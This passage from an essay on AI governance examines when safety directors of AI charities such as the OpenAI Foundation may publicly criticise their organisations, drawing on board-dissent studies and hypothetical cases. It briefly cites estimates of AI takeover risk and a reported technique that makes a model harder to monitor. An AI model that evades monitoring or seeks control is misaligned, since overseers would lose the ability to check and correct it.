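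In a footnote, he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. A constant 4 percent a year would come to about 11.5 percent over three years, so he apparently expects the risk to grow. He described the numbers as his subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

Christiano added that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular," and that people should judge OpenAI and its competitors by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. This is consistent with his claim that OpenAI is not on track, because a company can have better safety practices than any competitor and still be part of an industry that is heading for disaster. He judged the industry's prospects and left open how OpenAI compares with the others.

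When a well-known safety researcher joins a company's board, people may assume that he approves of how it handles safety. A director who never comments does nothing to correct that assumption. Christiano's disclaimer also addressed this problem by telling readers not to rely on his presence, which made it harder for anyone to use his name as a guarantee.

His warning was far more alarming than anything Toner had written about OpenAI, yet it was probably easier for the organization to accept. He did not rank OpenAI below a competitor. He could cite OpenAI's own forecast and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to support his concerns, and he praised the other directors for taking them seriously. He published his own essay as he joined the board, so he had no confidential board discussions to reveal, and no colleague could complain that he had misled them about his views. Like Kolter,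 he has no director's duties to the company's stockholders.

Christiano's essay shows that a sitting director can publicly say the organization falls short of an acceptable level of safety, if he does it carefully. It does not prove that OpenAI has become more tolerant since 2023, because there are so many differences between the cases.

Continuing to give public estimates will be harder. Suppose that after a year of reading confidential safety reports, Christiano raises his estimate for the next 12 months from 4 percent to 10. Readers will suspect that he has seen something alarming inside OpenAI, even if he cites only public research. If he stops giving estimates, they may suspect the same thing. He could avoid this by citing public evidence that would be enough on its own to justify each change.

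### The dismissed researchers' letter to the committee

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, about a month after Christiano announced that he was joining the SSC, the three published a complaint in an open letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

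*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research organization that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR.

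In the letter, the three denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on September 1 that a new technique might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies, but OpenAI was still developing them during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and had discussed this work with board members and senior executives. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting, and had reported it within minutes.

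They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors ongoing access, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes them as accusing the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Their letter is milder and shows affection for OpenAI and its staff.

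OpenAI answered on October 9. In a post on X, it accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. Neither Forlini nor Bot Mutiny describes a separate reply from the SSC.

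Neither account is easy to check. The three had an interest in presenting themselves well, and an employer may have legitimate reasons to keep the details of a personnel investigation private. But the three gave specific explanations that OpenAI could contradict, while OpenAI's accusations were too general to test.

The dispute directly affects the directors on the committee, who rely on safety staff to tell them what is going wrong. Scovell worried that employees would stop being candid if directors talked to the press, but according to the letter, OpenAI employees were becoming afraid to speak because of how the company had treated their colleagues. The three also mentioned a rumor that they had shared a board-level memo, and they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the allegation with them. An employee who heard that might hesitate to contact a director, even for a legitimate reason.

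A committee member could not properly publish evidence from the company's investigation, and without it she could not convincingly take either side. But she could publicly support clear written rules for working with outside auditors, since the letter and Altman's promise to give them access were both public. Such rules would help the remaining employees, whatever the truth about the three who left.

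## Studies of what follows when directors dissent in public

People who call a director's public criticism disloyal usually argue that it damages the organization, as Altman told Toner her paper had. Economists have measured such damage at listed companies, where the share price gives a daily estimate of the company's value. They have mainly studied two kinds of dissent. Chinese listed companies must publish the dissenting votes of independent directors, who have no material business ties to the company, and American directors occasionally announce that they are resigning over a conflict. Neither group closely resembles a director who stays on the board and writes a critical article.

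### How rarely directors dissent

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of board meetings in Israel, which can record disagreements that outsiders never hear about. According to *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016), directors disagreed with the chief executive in about 2 percent of meetings.

Jiang and colleagues found even less dissent in China. Since 2004, companies there have had to name the dissenters and publish their reasons. From 2004 to 2012, independent directors voted against or abstained on 859 proposals at 609 meetings, about 0.6 percent of all board meetings. On roughly two-thirds of those proposals, only one director dissented.

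Ma and Khanna found in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* that dissenting directors in China also tended to be polite, usually giving mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticizing management openly. In the published version, they report that dissent was more likely after the chair who had appointed the director left, or in the 60 days before a chair's departure. Directors apparently hold back because they feel obligated to the person who chose them, which is a reason to let someone other than the chair or chief executive choose a safety director.

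American companies almost never report that a director left in protest. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 3,825 filings from 2016 to 2024 in which companies in the S&P 500 index reported that a director or senior executive was leaving. Only four of the filings cited a disagreement. Disagreements are surely more common than that. When the investor Peter Thiel left the board of Meta in 2022, the company reported only that he would not stand for re-election, but journalists later described disputes over the company's spending on virtual worlds.

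The count also depends on what companies have to disclose. Agrawal and Chen studied disputes involving directors in *Boardroom brawls* (2017). Dewally and Peck note in *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (2010) that in an early version of that study, resignations over disputes more than doubled after 2004, when regulators began requiring companies to report such disagreements.

Eckstein and Granov partly blame two Delaware decisions of 2013 for the silence. In one, about the jewelry company Fuqi International, two directors had resigned because management mishandled an investigation by the board's audit committee. Vice Chancellor Glasscock, who later decided the bishop's case, let a lawsuit against them for breach of duty go ahead without distinguishing them from directors who had left quietly. He was concerned about directors who abandon a troubled company to the people harming it. The ruling came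 early in the case and found no one liable, but it shows that a safety director who resigns before she speaks, as she may be told to do, can face a claim that she neglected her duty by resigning.

### What happened to the companies

Jiang and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 2.0 to 2.6 percent, relative to the market, in the 21 days around the announcement of a dissenting vote. On the day of the announcement, newspapers published more than eight times their usual number of articles about the company and the disputed issue. Banks lent less to these companies over the following year than to similar companies without a dissent, and regulators penalized the companies with a dissent more often.

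Ninety-two percent of the proposals passed despite the dissent. But in the year after a dissent, the companies guaranteed fewer loans for affiliated businesses. Controlling shareholders can use such guarantees to shift their own risks onto everyone else. Better supervision may explain the change, or lenders may have become warier of accepting the guarantees.

For the United States, Dewally and Peck searched newspapers from 1990 to 2003 and analyzed 52 announcements that outside directors were resigning. They classified half as resignations over a conflict and half as resignations by directors who were too busy. For comparison, they randomly chose 52 companies whose directors had left without any announcement. When a director resigned over a conflict, the share price fell by 1.2 percent that day and by 3.1 percent over the few days around it. The longer record is more favorable to the dissenters:

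| | Conflict | Too busy | Quiet departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share return relative to the market, six months before | −17.9% | +3.3% | −9.1% |
| Companies that reported a loss before the departure | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Share return relative to the market, six months after | +27.9% | −4.4% | −5.0% |
| Share return relative to the market, twelve months after | +3.6% | −8.4% | −4.1% |
| Companies that changed top managers in the next year | 58% | 33% | 4% |
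| Companies that adopted new takeover defenses in the next year | 35% | 8% | 6% |

Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism pushes a weak board to act. The management changes support this conclusion, but the rebound in share prices was only weakly significant at six months and could not be distinguished from chance after a year. Seven of the 26 conflict companies left the stock exchange within six months, two of them after filing for bankruptcy. For the months after a company left, Dewally and Peck assumed that its shares had matched the market, which probably makes the average look better than it was.

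They also acknowledge that the shares may only have been recovering from an unusually bad period, and that a director may have resigned because she saw the management changes coming. Their "conflict" group includes seven resignations announced without a reason. Twelve other announcements blamed uncooperative management and two blamed poor performance, so the evidence about outright criticism comes from about 14 resignations.

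One of the four protests that Eckstein and Granov found followed a similar course. In 2016, six directors of the Williams Companies, a pipeline operator, resigned after failing to remove the chief executive. The share price fell by almost 6 percent in a week, then rose by nearly half over the following months as the company brought in more independent directors. But a pipeline company's share price depends on much besides its board.

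### Separating the speech from the trouble

Suppose a director votes against lending the company's money to the chairman's brother, and the shares drop by 3 percent when her vote becomes public. Investors may be reacting to the loan, which they had not known about, or to the quarrel on the board. Only the second is a cost of her dissent, because the bad loan had already made the company worth less and investors would have found out when the brother failed to repay it.

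Directors tend to dissent where something is already wrong. In China, dissent was more common at companies that had low profits and were owed large sums by affiliated businesses. In the American sample, the conflict companies' shares had trailed the market by about 40 percent over the year before the resignation. Comparing these companies with healthy ones would therefore make dissent look far more damaging than it was.

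Studies of unexpected director departures in general give some idea of how much of the harm after a public protest comes from the underlying trouble. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found in *The dark side of outside directors* (2010) that after an outside director left by surprise, the company's shares and operations did worse, and it was more likely to correct its past accounts and be sued for securities fraud. According to Gocek's summary in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), their test of cause and effect indicated that directors left because they expected trouble and that their leaving did not cause it. Much of what goes wrong after a protest would therefore probably have gone wrong anyway. But the test concerned departures, and a public accusation could still do some harm of its own.

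The size of the fall in China also suggests that news is the main cause. Jiang and colleagues found a larger drop, of 3.0 to 3.5 percent, at companies with few institutional investors. Small shareholders have fewer ways to learn about a company's problems, so they learn more from a dissenting vote. They may also panic more easily, which would produce the same pattern.

Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, studied independent directors in China who had publicly opposed a major company decision. The market reacted negatively at the company they criticized but positively at the other companies they served. If investors had regarded these directors as troublemakers, they should have marked down the other companies too. Investors seem to have valued directors who were willing to object, though this does not prove that the dissent did no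 harm to the company criticized.

Sometimes it plainly isn't harmless. Simon Michael's open dispute with his board led Littelfuse to put off a further investment in Shocking Technologies.

To isolate the effect of dissent, a study would need companies with the same hidden problem, where chance decided which directors spoke up. None of these studies has that. Jiang and colleagues come close when they study careers, because they compare dissenters with directors on the same board who voted the other way, and the company's troubles affect both groups equally. They cannot make this comparison for the company's value, since all its directors share one stock price.

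If the news that came out was bad, the average fall of 2 or 3 percent is roughly an upper limit on the immediate harm from the dissent itself. It excludes slower damage, such as executives becoming less candid with the board. A particular director also can't use it to predict the harm from her own article, since an average can hide a few very large losses.

### What happened to the dissenters

Among the Chinese directors, 10.7 percent of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1 percent of the others. Companies reappointed 44.6 percent of dissenters and 55.6 percent of the rest. Dissent seemed to threaten a director's seat mainly if she was young or little known.

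In the three years after dissenting, directors gained an average of 0.15 more board seats at other companies than colleagues who had not dissented, and lesser-known directors accounted for most of the gain. At companies punished by regulators, about 44 percent of independent directors received a penalty, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that having dissented on the matter reduced the risk to 31 percent.

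By contrast, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* concludes that directors who publicly object tend to lose more directorships and get no long-term reward. The comparison between colleagues on the same board is more persuasive, because it removes the effect of serving at a bad company. Still, 0.15 of a seat is a small reward, and a director would be unwise to count on it.

Resigning in protest seems to hurt a director's career much more than dissenting while she serves. Eckstein and Granov cite a study by Marshall in which directors who resigned in protest lost a net 85 percent of their board seats over the next five years. They infer that companies value directors who disagree while serving but avoid those who leave over a disagreement. That may be right, but the inference rests partly on comparing China with the United States. Directors also lose seats after a financial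 scandal at their company, so some of the loss may be punishment for having served there. Even so, the figure counts against the advice that a critic should always resign before speaking out.

Job security seems to make directors more willing to dissent. Independent directors in China may serve at most two three-year terms. Those in their first term, who still needed management's support for reappointment, were less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues on the same board. An AI organization that wants candor from its safety director could give her a single long, nonrenewable term.

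### From share prices to a charitable purpose

The Chinese dissents were mostly about money. Almost a third concerned investments, mergers and restructuring, and many of the rest concerned the accounts or deals with insiders. In the American sample, directors who left over a conflict were often finance professionals on the audit or compensation committee. In principle, at least, all these directors were protecting investors, so the share price was a fair measure of whether they succeeded.

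A safety director may be protecting people who own no shares. Suppose she writes that a profitable AI model needs six more months of testing, and the share price falls because investors expect the board to listen. Her colleagues at an ordinary company could call that a loss, but for a charity whose purpose is that AI should benefit humanity, the same fall might accompany a success.

However, the charity cannot ignore the money. A 2.6 percent fall in the value of the OpenAI Foundation's original $130 billion stake would cost it about $3.4 billion that it could have spent on its mission. Her colleagues could reasonably ask what she expected to achieve that would justify the loss. She would have a good answer if her article led to better testing of a dangerous model.

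Most charities have no share price, and the closest substitutes are probably donations and whether good staff stay. Donors may not react as investors do. Some ACLU donors, for example, objected to its proposed ban on criticism by directors. Those donors cared about free speech, so their reaction is a poor guide to how hospital donors would react, but donors to an AI safety charity might also prefer a board that argues openly about safety.

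The findings about directors apply more easily to an AI charity than those about prices. A charity's director can also feel indebted to the chair who recruited her, or worry about reappointment. But in China the law made the dissent public, so a director who voted no did not have to decide whether to contact a newspaper. A safety director who publishes an article chooses to make her dissent public, and her colleagues may resent that more than a recorded vote. If an AI charity published its directors' votes on safety questions, with short reasons that revealed nothing confidential, she could disagree in public without seeking publicity.

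## Six situations a safety director may face

In these six situations, a safety director sits on the board of a Delaware charity that controls an AI company. Unless noted otherwise, she sits only on that board, and her fellow directors can vote her out. Her position after she speaks depends on whom she owes her duty to, whether her information was public, whether she raised the matter internally first, whether she made clear that she spoke for herself, and who controls her seat.

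### Research that ranks her organization below a rival

Suppose she works at a university and publishes a study that scores the safety reports of five AI companies. A competitor comes first and the company her charity controls comes fourth. She used only published reports.

She owes her duty to the charity in light of its purposes, so losing a few customers does not make the study disloyal. Her colleagues could base a better objection on a 1958 California case, which Scovell cites for the rule that a director may not use her position to benefit another charity at the expense of her own. The competitor here is a business rather than a charity, but the objection would be similar. She can answer that she used her skills as a researcher rather than her position, though newspapers will cover the study partly because of that position.

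She might add that a charity founded to make AI benefit humanity gains when any AI company becomes safer. Scovell considers a version of this argument, that nonprofits have no real competitors because they all serve the public, but replies that a board must still protect its organization's fundraising, investments and intellectual property.

It is less important to raise the matter internally first here, because the study is not an objection to a pending decision. She would still be wise to let her colleagues check a draft for factual errors, without letting them approve the ranking. If she sat on the committee that reviewed the fourth-placed report, she should disclose that and expect her colleagues to ask why she didn't demand a better report.

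She should also disclose her board seat and any tie to the competitor, and say that the views are her own. Doing so will not stop journalists from using her title. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spoke as a private citizen and was not reporting the board's views. The headline was still *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

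A lawsuit against her would probably fail. It is more realistic that her colleagues will decline to re-elect her, or vote her out sooner.

### The same study from a director on both boards

If she also sits on the company's board, she has a second duty, and in most public benefit corporations she must weigh the study's financial cost to stockholders. At OpenAI she could cite the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, but nobody has tested whether that rule covers publishing an article.

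Her colleagues also have more reason to complain that she should have raised her concerns internally first, because the company's directors can demand a better safety report and she scored it instead. A disclaimer is less convincing from someone who helps direct the company. She should not trade shares in any company she ranks, because the study could move share prices and people would suspect her of profiting from what she knew.

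OpenAI's nonprofit could remove her from the company's board but keep her on its own board. That might even suit her, since she would no longer have a duty to stockholders but would still have a say over the mission. Christiano and Zico Kolter already have roughly this arrangement. An organization that expects its safety director to publish should probably give her a seat like theirs from the start.

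### Calling a release unsafe after voting against it

A safety director votes against releasing a model, is outvoted, and a week later tells an interviewer that the release was unsafe. She still owes her duty to the charity. The model and its safety report are public, but the board's vote is not. If she says she voted no, she reveals part of the board's deliberations, even though the vote was her own. The courts have not clearly settled whether a director may do that. She can avoid the problem by criticizing the published tests and leaving out the vote, although listeners may guess how she voted.

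Her no vote helps her, because Scovell thinks a director who never dissented from a decision should not disclose nonpublic information about it. But a no vote without an explanation does little to document her dissent. She should also have explained the danger to her colleagues, had her reasons recorded in the minutes and asked the board to reconsider. Scovell thinks she may keep campaigning internally, but warns that this can eventually obstruct other business and lose her votes at the next election.

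Using the word "unsafe" is also risky, because if the model later harms someone, the victim's lawyers will quote her. She would do better to identify the published result that worries her and the further test she wanted. Even then, she should start by saying that she does not speak for the board. Her colleagues could censure her the same week, and she could be removed if they decide they can no longer work with her.

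Christiano's interview shows how far a sitting director has gone in public criticism. He argued that AI developers should not keep improving their training algorithms while their security is too weak to prevent theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said. He was criticizing a practice across the industry, including at OpenAI, rather than a vote he had lost. According to Constantin, Christiano thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but he did not describe anyone's position.

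He also put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1, after writing 4 percent in September. He explained the change mainly with public evidence, such as the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. But he also said intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic had gained enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Patel mentioned outside researchers who had accessed OpenAI's internal code, but listeners could not tell whether Christiano's estimate of the damage came from public reports or from his committee.

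### Unpublished test results for a journalist

Suppose a safety director gives a journalist unpublished test results showing that a model is much better at planning cyberattacks than the company has admitted. She owes the charity confidentiality even if she says she is acting for herself. Most lawyers would call this a breach, but Scovell found no ruling against a director who gained nothing from a leak, and the later decision against Simon Michael is no longer binding.

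If she never took the results to the board, she has almost no defense. Even if she did, she might not qualify for an exception as generous as the one for company lawyers. After Enron collapsed, American regulators and the bar association allowed a lawyer to reveal a client company's secrets to outsiders on three conditions: the conduct breaks the law, disclosure is necessary to prevent or repair a substantial injury, and senior managers and the board have failed to respond adequately. A reckless but lawful release would not meet the first condition.

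A leak can also do unintended damage. The results might teach readers how to misuse the model. If the results are in a memo from the company's lawyers, giving the memo to a reporter may waive its legal protection, and people suing the company could then obtain it. If she stays anonymous, suspicion will fall on others. OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers, for example, felt they had to deny a leak.

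Her colleagues would probably remove her. They could also sue, but would struggle to prove how much money the leak cost. A director convinced that people will die may break her duty anyway. That might be morally right, but outside the European Union the law would give her little protection.

### The same results for the attorney general

Now suppose she shows the results to the board and asks for a delay. The board refuses, so she sends the results to the attorney general, who is a much more suitable recipient than a reporter. Scovell would allow this because the director went to the board first.

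The results probably belong to the company, not the charity, so the company could object that a charity's director had no right to hand them over. At OpenAI she has a good reply, since the memorandum with California already gives the attorney general a role in monitoring the safety committee. Elsewhere she should ask her own lawyer first. She should send only the pages that matter, mark them as confidential, and state in a cover letter that she is not acting for the board.

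The attorney general can do little if he finds that the board considered the danger properly and broke no law, as he may. Scovell expects most such disputes to be ordinary disagreements and warns that an investigation can drain a nonprofit's resources. The director is unlikely to be personally liable if she acted in good faith. Her colleagues might still quietly decline to re-elect her, and most US whistleblower laws protect employees, not directors.

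### Leaving and stating her reasons

A director who resigns no longer has to guide the charity, but she probably still has to keep its secrets. Before she goes, she should put her objections to the board in writing and give it a chance to respond. She should also consider whether she is abandoning a problem that only the board can fix, because a Delaware judge has let a lawsuit proceed against directors who did that.

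Helen Toner's departure was not a protest resignation, but it shows how to give a reason without revealing secrets. In a few posts in November, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to dismiss Sam Altman had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company." She did not describe what he had withheld until she gave interviews the following year. Her posts were safe, but too general for readers to judge whether she was right.

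Once a safety director has left the board, she no longer risks removal, and few people will think she speaks for the board. She still risks a lawsuit if she reveals confidential information, and other companies may drop her from their boards.

At a listed company such as Anthropic, she also has a right of reply. Under the instructions to *Form 8-K*, the company must show her its account of the disagreement no later than the day it files that account. If she replies by letter, the company must also file her letter within two business days. The same rules apply if she refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement, or if the company removes her for cause. They do not apply if the board does not nominate her again, so a board can still drop a critic without explaining why.

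The regulator's staff read "disagreement" broadly. According to PwC's *Section 217 Item 5.02*, the term includes a dispute over how the board dealt with a director accused of leaking. If a colleague resigned because she thought the board had treated an accused director unfairly, the company would have to disclose her reason.

| What she does | Most realistic consequence | Settled | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
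| Ranks her organization below a rival | Non-renewal or removal | One director cannot speak for the board | Honest criticism based on public facts is not disloyal |
| Does so while on both boards | Loss of the company seat | She owes duties to both organizations | OpenAI's rule on safety decisions covers an article |
| Calls a release unsafe | Censure or removal | The First Amendment does not bind a private board | She may not reveal her own vote |
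| Gives test results to a journalist | Removal, perhaps a lawsuit | She may not profit from confidential information | A leak is disloyal even if she gains nothing |
| Gives them to the attorney general | Non-renewal | He may enforce the charity's purpose | She may volunteer confidential documents to him |
| Resigns and explains | Loss of seats elsewhere | A listed company must disclose a known disagreement that made her resign | How long she must keep the charity's secrets |

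### Writing the answers into her mandate

An organization could settle much of this before she joins. Even Scovell, who wants a strict legal duty of confidentiality, would let an organization waive it in its bylaws or code of ethics. A speech clause might read:

> A director may publicly give her own opinion of the organization's conduct, including its safety decisions, if she relies on public information and states that she does not speak for the board. The board will not treat such an opinion as a breach of duty or as grounds for removal.

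This would protect the ranking study and most criticism of a release. Vaguer wording, such as permission for "responsible" comment, would leave her guessing what her colleagues will tolerate. OpenAI's dismissed researchers complained of similar uncertainty among its staff. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

The clause should also override any earlier promise not to criticize. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and signed its standard departure agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause. He first discussed this publicly when readers asked about it under the forum version of his essay, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One of them found his explanation reasonable, but a director's freedom to criticize should not depend on an old employment document that the public has never seen.

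When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions." That statement gives him no legal right to criticize OpenAI, but a board majority that removed him for giving an accurate interview would have trouble explaining the decision. Even a written right would not make every director speak bluntly. Some readers of Christiano's essay understood that he had softened its tone because he was joining the board.

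Recording a dissent has smaller drawbacks. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), Britain's code for listed companies, provides that boards should record directors' unresolved concerns in the minutes, though a company may depart from this if it explains why. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-1.6 Directors' Access to Independent Advice* (2011) also lets a director submit her dissent in writing, which makes it harder for a secretary to leave out the director's reasons. The main drawbacks are that directors may have their real arguments outside the meeting, and that opponents in a lawsuit may obtain the record.

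Under the Bahraini rule, a director with serious unresolved concerns should also consider independent advice. Scovell thinks the organization should sometimes pay for it, because keeping the dispute confidential is worth the expense. A mandate could let the safety director choose a lawyer and spend up to a fixed amount without a vote, so that the majority she disagrees with doesn't decide whether she gets help. But advice takes time, and a cautious lawyer will often tell her to say less.

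OpenAI's agreement with California provides for twice-yearly meetings, which are the closest working model for a direct line to the regulator. An AI charity could offer such meetings to every safety director and let her set part of the agenda. Executives might then treat any conversation with her as one with the government, and the attorney general would need staff who can understand a safety evaluation. A director's own government ties are not a substitute for these meetings. Christiano also advises a federal center that tests AI models, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

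### A departure statement modeled on the auditor's

British law has a well-developed model for public statements by people leaving a post. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, an auditor who leaves a listed company, bank or insurer for any reason must send it a statement explaining why. Failing to do so is a crime. The auditor must send a copy to the audit regulator at the same time. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts or ask a court for permission not to. The court can grant this if the auditor is using the statement "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter," and can make the auditor pay the company's costs. If the company does not go to court, the auditor also files a copy with the registrar of companies.

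The auditor must give reasons, so the company can hardly call the auditor disloyal for doing so. A charity could do something similar by requiring every departing safety director to explain why she is leaving and promising to publish her statement within 14 days. An independent lawyer could first remove dangerous technical details. Under Britain's governance code and the Bahraini rule, a departing director's statement goes only to the board, which is much less useful if her concerns are about the board.

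Sir Donald Brydon, who led an independent review of British auditing, found that the vast majority of auditors' resignation statements contained little of substance, according to *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022), an article from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. He proposed requiring auditors who resign to answer five questions, including whether they had disagreed with the company's audit committee, whether the company had withheld information and whether trust had broken down.

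A departing safety director could answer similar questions about whether she left over a safety decision, whether managers withheld test results, and whether the board refused her independent advice. If she is leaving only because she has a new job, three short answers would prevent much speculation.

ICAEW warned that auditors might need legal advice before answering Brydon's questions, which would delay the statement. The British government also worried about liability, though auditors told ICAEW that liability was not why their statements were so uninformative. At an AI charity, some good candidates might also refuse a seat that they could not leave quietly.

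### Limits on removal and the risk of hearing less

A speech clause does little to protect a safety director if a majority can remove her next month without giving a reason. In Britain, only a company's members, not its directors, can remove its auditor before the auditor's term ends, by a vote at a meeting with special notice. A charity without members could require an outside body's consent to remove the safety director, or list the permitted grounds for removal and exclude opinions that the speech clause protects. The charity should also protect her seat on the safety committee, where she sees the test results.

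Such limits also protect incompetent directors. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Filling any protected seat carries the same risk, but a fixed term limits how long a bad director stays.

It is much harder to make managers confide in an outspoken director. Scovell observed that nonprofit managers firmly believe public quarrels reduce donations. She knew of no detailed study that had tested this, but thought the belief alone was enough to affect how managers treat their boards. An executive might send a critic every document she is entitled to but share his doubts only with a friendlier director. He has better grounds for this if she has leaked before, but he may distrust her even if she has used only public facts.

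A mandate could entitle her to the same safety documents as the chair and let her question staff without a manager present. The organization could also log what it sends to each director. That record would show whether she received fewer documents, but not whether someone phoned a colleague instead of her.

How much a safety director risks by criticizing her organization publicly depends on her powers. If she sits on a committee that can halt a release, she may lose more than she gains, because staff may stop telling her about the dangers she could vote to stop. A director who can only ask questions and be outvoted has less to lose, and public criticism may be the most useful thing she can contribute.
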